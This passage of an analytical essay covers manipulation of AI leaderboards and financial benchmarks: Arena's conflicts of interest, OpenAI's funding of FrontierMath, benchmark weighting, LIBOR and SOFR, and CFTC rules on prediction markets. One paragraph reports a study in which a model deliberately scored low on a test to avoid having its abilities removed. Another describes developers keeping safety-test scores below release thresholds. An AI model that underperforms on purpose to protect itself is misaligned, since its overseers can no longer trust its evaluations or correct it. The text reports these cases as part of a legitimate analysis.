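Arena also earns money from the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025, it launched a paid service called AI Evaluations for businesses and model developers. By June 2026, the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

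Maureen Zhang's *LMArena* (2025) lists AI developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as Arena's primary customers. A developer that provided a tenth of Arena's revenue would be paying $10 million a year, about five times what people had traded on the November contracts. Arena could please such a customer without inventing votes, because it decides how often each model appears, when a new model joins the ranking and how the formula treats style.

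Arena's pricing creates a further conflict of interest. According to Sacra, customers pay by the number of contests, votes and questions they use, so Arena earns more when developers test more. Zhang describes private testing as a way for developers to choose the best of dozens of candidates. If developers pay for these private tests, the strict limit on variants that Singh and colleagues proposed would reduce Arena's revenue.

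Arena also has a strong reason to stay neutral, because developers would pay less for scores that nobody trusted. There is no public evidence that a payment has changed a model's rank. Singh and colleagues found that large developers received far more data than small ones, but they published five months before Arena launched its paid service, so that service can't have caused the difference.

TechCrunch says that the companies Arena ranks also back it, and that Arena's founders defend their position as "structural neutrality". SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) lists only investment firms, not AI developers, as investors for January. But some of Arena's investors also own shares in companies on the leaderboard. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic. An investor with shares in both Arena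 and a developer might gain if that developer ranked higher, but would lose if a scandal destroyed Arena's reputation.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also fund the creation of a test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with the help of professional mathematicians. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved roughly 25% of the problems. Some of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was funding the work.

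OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding some solutions for an independent check. On a 300-problem test, knowing the answers to 30 more problems would add ten percentage points to a score. Even without training on the answers, a developer could use the problems to choose between versions of a model.

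The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI's higher score of 25% may reflect differences in testing, since OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model, more computing power and a different set of problems. Neither result shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. The funding gave OpenAI an opportunity to inflate its score, and with only a verbal promise, outsiders had no way to check whether it had.

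### When a lower score is better

Some scores affect whether a company can release a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as hacking needs stronger safeguards before release. A developer in a hurry would therefore prefer a score just below the threshold. It could get one without anyone giving a false answer, by allowing the model too little time, using poor instructions or stopping the test early.

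If a model passes a test once in 20 runs, its developer could report a 5% success rate or report that the model can do the task. The developer would want to report the best run on a public leaderboard, but might prefer the average for a safety decision. Outsiders need to know the number of runs in both cases, because the best run can overstate the model's ability and the average can understate it.

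A model may also be able to lower its own score. In 2024, Apollo Research gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test after letting it find documents saying that a high score would lead to the removal of some of its abilities. The model got about a third of the questions right, compared with nearly all when the documents gave it a reason to do well. The researchers designed the situation to encourage this behavior, so the result doesn't show how often models do the same in real safety tests.

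Arena now publishes a ranking that could influence such decisions. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) explains that Arena's new alignment ranking is based on whether models take actions that users didn't request, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. OpenAI's models took several top places in the first version, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. A developer that wants to look safe can raise its score by making its models more honest or by teaching them to recognize the kinds of tasks that Arena measures.

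## Which designs and rules remove the incentive?

Manipulation pays when the gain on a contract exceeds the cost of moving the measure that determines its payout. The measure's publisher can raise that cost. An exchange can make the payout less sensitive to changes in the measure, limit how many contracts one person holds, or refuse to list the contract.

### How much should each trade count?

A benchmark's publisher decides how much weight to give each trade, and the weights determine how much it costs to move the benchmark. In *Robust benchmark design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2021) treat choosing the weights as an estimation problem. The publisher wants to know what an asset is worth but sees only trades, and some traders profit if the estimate is wrong.

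Suppose a benchmark is the plain average of 100 trades, and a trader holds 10,000 contracts that pay the benchmark price. She buys one unit for $1 more than it is worth. This costs her $1 but raises the average by a cent, which earns her $100 on the contracts. If the publisher weights trades by size, and the 100 trades total 50,000 units, the same purchase earns her only 20 cents.

A benchmark should give very little weight to small trades, because anyone can afford to make one at a false price. himaginary (2014), in the Japanese blog post *頑健なベンチマークの設計*, quotes this finding from the introduction to the first version of Duffie and Dworczak's paper. himaginary also quotes their finding that the best benchmark will typically allow some manipulation, even when the publisher could choose weights that would make everyone trade honestly.

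Weights that discourage manipulation can waste information. Suppose one trade covers 900 units and 100 others cover one unit each, and each trade's price typically misses the asset's value by 10 cents. A plain average of all 101 prices will typically be off by about 1 cent. Weighting by size gives the large trade 90% of the weight, so the benchmark will typically be off by about 9 cents. A publisher who expects little manipulation may do better to accept some of it than that much noise.

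Weights between these two extremes let traders gain weight by splitting their trades. If a trade's weight grows with the square root of its size, a 100-unit trade has a weight of 10, but a trader who splits it into 100 one-unit trades gets a combined weight of 100. Splitting gains nothing when weight is proportional to size. Duffie and Dworczak's 2014 version shows that if the publisher can't detect or deter splitting, the volume-weighted average is the most accurate of the weighted averages that are right on average.

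Even this benchmark fails if the trader holds enough contracts. In the example, overpaying becomes profitable once she has more than 50,000 contracts, the number of units traded. Changing the weights can't fix this, because to deter her completely, each trade's weight would have to be no more than its size divided by the number of her contracts, and those weights would be too small to add up to one. Contracts on a benchmark often far outnumber the trades behind it, as Zhang (2019) points out, so weighting alone will often not be enough.

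Jarrow and Li (2022) reach the opposite conclusion about volume weighting. In their model, where a large trader can hide her trades in an otherwise competitive market, volume weighting encourages her to manipulate and equal weighting discourages it. The two results depend on different assumptions about how trades reach the market and what they cost. In the Indian share case, the alleged manipulator was mostly trading with himself, which costs little, so the volume he created shouldn't be given much weight.

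A publisher can combine the two methods. The reference rate behind the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's bitcoin futures splits an hour into 12 five-minute slices, takes the volume-weighted median price in each, and averages the 12 medians with equal weight. A burst of trading in one slice can then affect only one of the 12 medians.

### An average or a middle value?

When a benchmark draws on several markets, the publisher also has to choose between a mean and a median. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) shows that the better choice depends on what the manipulator has to pay for.

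Suppose five exchanges all show the same price, and she needs to raise the benchmark by $1. In the table's first cost column, moving the price on an exchange costs her $1,000 times the square of the move in dollars. In the second, she pays a flat $1,000 for each exchange whose price she moves, however large the move. In the third, she pays the same costs as in the first, plus a flat $10,000 per exchange.

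| Benchmark | Cost depends on distance | Flat cost | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $5,000 | $1,000 | $32,500 |
| Mean of the middle three | $4,000 | $2,000 | $36,750 |
| Median | $3,000 | $3,000 | $33,000 |

Suppose a manipulator wants to raise a benchmark built from five exchanges' prices by $1. If her cost depends only on how far she moves each price, the cheapest way to raise the mean is to move all five prices by $1, while raising the median requires moving only three. If her cost depends only on how many exchanges she manipulates, she can raise the mean by moving one price by $5, but she still has to move three to raise the median. When both matter, the best defense can be to drop the extreme prices and average the rest.

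Hernando-Veciana thinks this explains why traditional benchmarks often use means and blockchain price feeds often use medians. Every blockchain transaction costs a fee whatever its size, and traders can briefly borrow huge sums at little cost, so moving a price a long way may cost little more than moving it slightly. The losses can be large. In the attack on the trading platform Mango Markets, a trader used $10 million to inflate the price of a token that served as collateral, then borrowed and withdrew more than $116 million against it.

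Training an AI model on a leaked test takes roughly the same effort however much it raises the score, so a median of test scores should be harder to rig than a mean. The counts by Gordienko and colleagues only partly support this, since the median was harder to rig than the mean on MMLU but slightly easier on BIG-Bench Hard.

Adding price sources reduces the incentive to manipulate if the sources are separate. In the simplest model of manipulation, a trader with 1,000 contracts made $1,000. If the contracts had settled on the average price in three equally thin, unconnected markets, she would have made $333. But if other traders keep the three prices together, as they do for bitcoin, one market is already as hard to move as all three combined.

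### From opinions to recorded loans

Banks could change the rates they submitted for LIBOR at no cost, so neither a mean nor a median could have made manipulation expensive. LIBOR's main replacement for dollar contracts, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), is based on actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes the volume-weighted median, the rate that splits the money lent in half. The last bank panel for dollar LIBOR stopped submitting rates in June 2023.

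More than $1 trillion of loans enter SOFR on a normal day. The most used dollar LIBOR was meant to measure the rate on large banks' three-month borrowing, which often came to less than $1 billion a day. If someone added $10 billion of loans at an absurdly high rate to $1 trillion of ordinary ones, SOFR, which is a median, would move only from the 50th percentile of the ordinary loans to the 50.5th.

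Replacing LIBOR with SOFR removed some protection that banks had. LIBOR rose when lenders worried about banks, so a bank that lent at LIBOR earned more when its own borrowing became more expensive. The loans behind SOFR are secured, so SOFR doesn't reliably rise at those times. It can also jump for technical reasons. On September 17, 2019, it went from 2.43% to 5.25% when cash ran short, and it fell back the next day. But contracts usually use an average of the rate over a period, and that jump adds only about 0.03 percentage points to a 90-day average.

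Some borrowers wanted to know their interest rate in advance, as they had with LIBOR, so the Chicago Mercantile Exchange began to publish "term SOFR", which it calculates from the prices of SOFR futures. The rates on loans that use term SOFR therefore depend on a derivatives market. The committee that oversaw the US transition from LIBOR accepted term SOFR for business loans but, unusually for a benchmark, recommended against using it in most derivatives, partly to keep trading in the futures market that supplies the rate.

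Regulators also set standards for publishers. In July 2013, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) issued 19 principles for financial benchmarks. Under these principles, publishers should base a benchmark on real transactions in an active market where possible, disclose the method and which data take priority, control conflicts of interest, consult users before major changes, and keep records for auditors. Publishers may still use expert judgment when trades are scarce, but they need rules for doing so.

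IOSCO wrote these principles for finance, and they don't bind AI leaderboards. Arena would do fairly well on disclosure, since it publishes its ranking code and a log of changes. It would have more trouble with conflicts of interest, because the companies it ranks are its main customers.

### Safeguards for leaderboards

Voter checks make false votes more expensive, but they also exclude some honest ones. Counting only votes on new questions would make Huang and colleagues' attack far more expensive, but it would discard honest votes on common questions, which may be the ones users care about most. Logins and identity checks drive away some honest visitors. If half of them left, a margin of error of six points would grow to about 8.5, and the people who stayed might have different tastes from those who left.

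For a fixed test, the publisher can hide the questions, replace them regularly, or do both. Suppose a developer trains a model on 200 questions from a 1,000-question test, and the model would otherwise have got half of them right. Its score rises by ten points. If the publisher then replaces half of the test's questions at random, about five of those points disappear. The new questions may be harder or easier, so to compare old and new scores, the publisher needs to run old models again or use results on the questions it kept. If the questions are secret, outsiders can't find mistakes in them. Secrecy also fails if the publisher shares the questions with a developer that paid for them, as Epoch AI did with most of FrontierMath.

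Requiring developers to declare one version of a model before testing, and to accept whatever score it gets, would deal with hidden variants. A limit of three variants would still leave some luck in the result. With about 1,000 votes each, the highest score among three identical copies is about 9 points too high on average, whereas the score of a single declared copy is right on average.

Developers have a reasonable use for private tests, since they want to find out which version people prefer. Arena could let them test as many versions as they like, then make them choose one and start its public score from zero. Luck in the private votes would no longer carry over to the public score, but real differences between the versions would. The drawback would be a wait for enough new votes, which may be why Arena keeps the old ones. A developer could still choose a version that charms voters and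 is worse at everything else.

Publishing the uncertainty in scores makes a tiny lead less valuable. If two models are a point apart and each score has a 95% margin of error of six points, the leader has only about a 59% chance of being the better model. Arena could print that percentage next to the ranks. Thirty-five false votes might then lower the percentage from 59% to 50%, instead of moving a model from second place to first.

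Declaring a tie when the margins of error overlap is simpler, but it moves the threshold to the point where they stop overlapping. Under Robinhood's tie rule, for example, a manipulator could win by creating a tie. The margins also account only for chance in the sample of votes, not for the possibility that someone has rigged some of them.

### Contracts that pay less for a push

In the simplest model, averaging the settlement price over six equal slices of time reduced the trader's profit from $1,000 to $28, assuming she pushed the price in only one slice. If the price falls back after each slice and she pushes it again in the next, she makes about $28 six times, or $167 in all. Averaging over n slices therefore divides her profit by only n, rather than n², if she pushes the price in every slice.

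Averaging the price over a period helps even less if the price stays where a manipulator puts it, because a single push just before the period starts then affects the whole average. In the Manifold experiment, more than half of the gap remained after 60 days, so averaging over an hour or even a week would do little to protect a bet on the odds in a quiet market.

Late trading in bitcoin fell after Polymarket began averaging prices, although last-second moves had reversed only partly. Averaging may have helped partly because a manipulator who wants to influence a one-minute average cheaply has to push the price early, before she knows how close the outcome will be.

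Kyle suggests settling contracts on a price averaged over several minutes to several days, because large traders often prefer to sell gradually and such a contract in effect does this for them when it expires. This reason is unrelated to manipulation. The drawback is that people who need to match the price at a particular moment would be paid on a slightly different price.

Lengthening the contract makes the price less likely to end close to the level that decides the bet. Assuming that bitcoin's five-minute moves are of their usual size and follow a bell curve, a manipulator who can move the price by 0.02% can turn a loss into a win in about 8% of five-minute contracts, 5% of fifteen-minute contracts and 0.5% of one-day contracts. But bettors have to wait longer for their money, and if they bet much more on each contract, a manipulator also gains more by changing the result.

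An exchange could also wait until the period ends, then pick one moment from it at random and settle contracts on that reading. If it picks one of six slices, a push in a single slice has a one-in-six chance of counting. The trader with ordinary contracts would expect to make $28, the same as under averaging, or $167 if she pushed in every slice. Random settlement protects against manipulation no better than averaging in this model, and it settles honest traders' contracts on a single reading, which may be unusually high or low. Those traders also have to trust whoever draws the slice.

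Settling on a random day in December, or on the month's average, would work less well for a contract on Arena's ranking than for one on a price. A manipulated price can return to normal, but false votes cast on December 1 still count on December 31 unless Arena removes them. Either method would still help somewhat, because the manipulator would have to vote before she knew how close the race would be, and Arena would have longer to find her votes.

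A payoff that rises gradually removes the large reward for pushing a price just past a threshold. In the earlier example, each contract paid a dollar if the price ended above $100 and nothing otherwise. A trader with 1,000 contracts made $990 by pushing up a price that was 20 cents short. If the payment instead rose evenly from nothing at $98 to a dollar at $102, each extra dollar on the price would add only 25 cents per contract, and the most she could make by pushing it would be about $63. But she would have a small incentive to push the price anywhere between $98 and $102, whereas before she had one only if the price was going to finish close enough to $100.

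A contract on Arena could pay 50 cents, plus a cent for every point by which a model leads its closest rival or minus a cent for every point by which it trails. An extra point would be worth $100 to someone with 10,000 contracts. Gaining that point would take about 35 useful votes, which cost $175 under the middle assumptions in the previous section, so rigging would lose money. Rigging would still be profitable in the cheap case, at three cents a vote. Bettors may also find this contract less appealing than a simple bet on which model comes first.

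### Limits on positions

Profit from an ordinary contract grows with the square of the position, so a limit of 500 contracts instead of 1,000 would cut the trader's gain from $1,000 to $250. With a threshold contract, the same limit would halve the payout, and the widest gap between the price and the threshold that the trader could profitably close would shrink from $2 to about $1.41.

A position limit works only if the exchange knows who owns each account, because ten accounts with 500 contracts each make a position of 5,000. The limit also has to be low compared with the cost of moving the measure. In the cheap case for Arena, 890 contracts were enough to break even. At 30 cents per contract, a limit below that would cap each trader's stake at about $267. Serious forecasters would then have little reason to take part, and the price would carry less information.

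An exchange could instead base the limit on the primary market. Before listing a bet on another contract's odds, it could estimate the cost of pushing those odds past the bet's threshold and cap the total payout below that cost. It would have to keep updating the estimate, because the odds can move close to the threshold within minutes, and pushing them across from just below it costs almost nothing.

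### What US rules require

US exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". This is one of 23 core principles that the CFTC enforces, but in practice exchanges apply it to their own products first (O'Boyle 2026, *Sports Contracts ‘Based On Actions Of Single Individual’ May Be Manipulation Risk*). An exchange sends the CFTC a "self-certification", often a template with blanks for the names, and may list the contract if the CFTC doesn't object by the planned listing date. The exchange isn't a neutral judge, because it earns money from the contracts it certifies.

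On March 12, 2026, CFTC staff issued an advisory on how the principle applies to prediction markets. According to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, exchanges should name the data source that will settle each kind of contract, assess how hard that source is to manipulate, and monitor trading in real time. The advisory warns about sports contracts that depend on an injury or on one person's action, such as a referee's call. It treats contracts on the combined performance of many people over a long period as safer, because no single person can easily change the result.

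That reasoning can mislead for leaderboards. A broad measure is hard to move far, but a small move may be enough to change the outcome of a contract with a threshold. Arena's ranking combines the votes of a great many people over months, yet in the spring about 35 votes could have changed the leader.

On the same day, the CFTC opened a consultation on prediction markets, including what the manipulation standard should mean. Exchanges listed about 1,600 event contracts in 2025, up from about five a year between 2006 and 2020. The consultation closed on April 30, according to Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*.

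The first proposal that followed, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), published in June, dealt mainly with a different question: how the agency would decide whether a contract is contrary to the public interest. US law allows the agency to ban contracts on that ground if they involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. freewritings.law's *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026) lists "discrete-action contracts" and sports events below college level among the types the proposal disfavored. Contracts on economic indicators, elections and awards would generally fall outside this review.

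The CFTC approved the final version of the rule on December 4. Gayed (2026) reports in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that a contract "involves" one of the listed activities only if something that happens in that activity determines the payout. Even then, the CFTC will weigh the public interest before it bans the contract. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

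Other measures deal with surveillance and sales. In November, the CFTC adopted a rule specifying the data that exchanges must report about event contracts. The rule applies from January 29, 2027, and requires exchanges to collect traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). On December 3, the agency proposed limits on advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers and the use of credit cards. Earlier in the autumn, it had proposed writing its claim to "exclusive jurisdiction" over these markets into its rules (Law360, *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*).

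None of these measures deals specifically with bets on another market's odds or on an AI leaderboard. Neither kind of bet is among the five listed activities, so both depend on the general standard against manipulation. The new definition may also let some bets on odds avoid the public-interest review. A contract on whether the odds of a war will pass 50% settles on a price, not on events in the war, so an exchange could argue that it doesn't involve war.

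Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* (2026) explains that the law also exempts contracts on changes in the price or level of certain commodities from this review, but it is unclear whether a prediction market's odds would count. The June proposal covered only part of the consultation, and Cleary Gottlieb expected more rules to follow, so the CFTC could still address these bets directly. The CFTC's standards bind only registered exchanges, and Polymarket was not one when it offered the bet on Harris's odds in September 2024.

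### Refuse in advance or punish afterwards?

The argument for refusing a contract is strongest when manipulation is hard to prove. LIDW's *Assessing Market Manipulation Claims in Benchmark Trading Matters* points out that investigators may need to look at a firm's whole strategy to tell whether a trade was meant to move the price or to hedge.

Punishment also has to make up for the cases investigators miss. If a manipulator has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, she must expect that getting caught would mean losing her profit and paying a fine at least nine times as large. By that standard, Optiver's penalty was large enough and George Santos's was far too small.

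The argument for surveillance is that refusing to list a contract also stops honest trading. Macey and Enriques would accept that loss for contracts that are easy to corrupt and provide little information, but many useful forecasts also depend on a few people or a single source. If an exchange can prevent manipulation by averaging, as Polymarket largely did with its five-minute bitcoin bets, refusing the contract would go further than necessary.

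The new identity data should make surveillance easier, but only in the markets the rule covers. If a registered exchange ran both the primary market and a side bet on its odds, it could check whether the same people were buying in both. It could also bar holders of the side bet from trading in the primary market before settlement, although friends could still trade for them. For a contract on Arena, the exchange would know who won the bet but not who cast the votes. It would need Arena's help to match bettors to voters, and Arena would need to know who its voters were.

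Refusing to list yes-or-no bets on another market's odds seems the better choice. These bets offer little hedging, a manipulated price in a thin market may last too long for averaging to help, and manipulation damages a forecast that other people use. The case for refusing contracts on leaderboards is less clear, because people outside the AI companies may want to know who is likely to lead. An exchange could pay on the size of the lead and wait for Arena to check the votes before settling. Refusing these contracts would remove the bettors' motive to manipulate rankings but not the developers', who may gain more from first place than any bettor. Only the leaderboard can control the developers' private variants.
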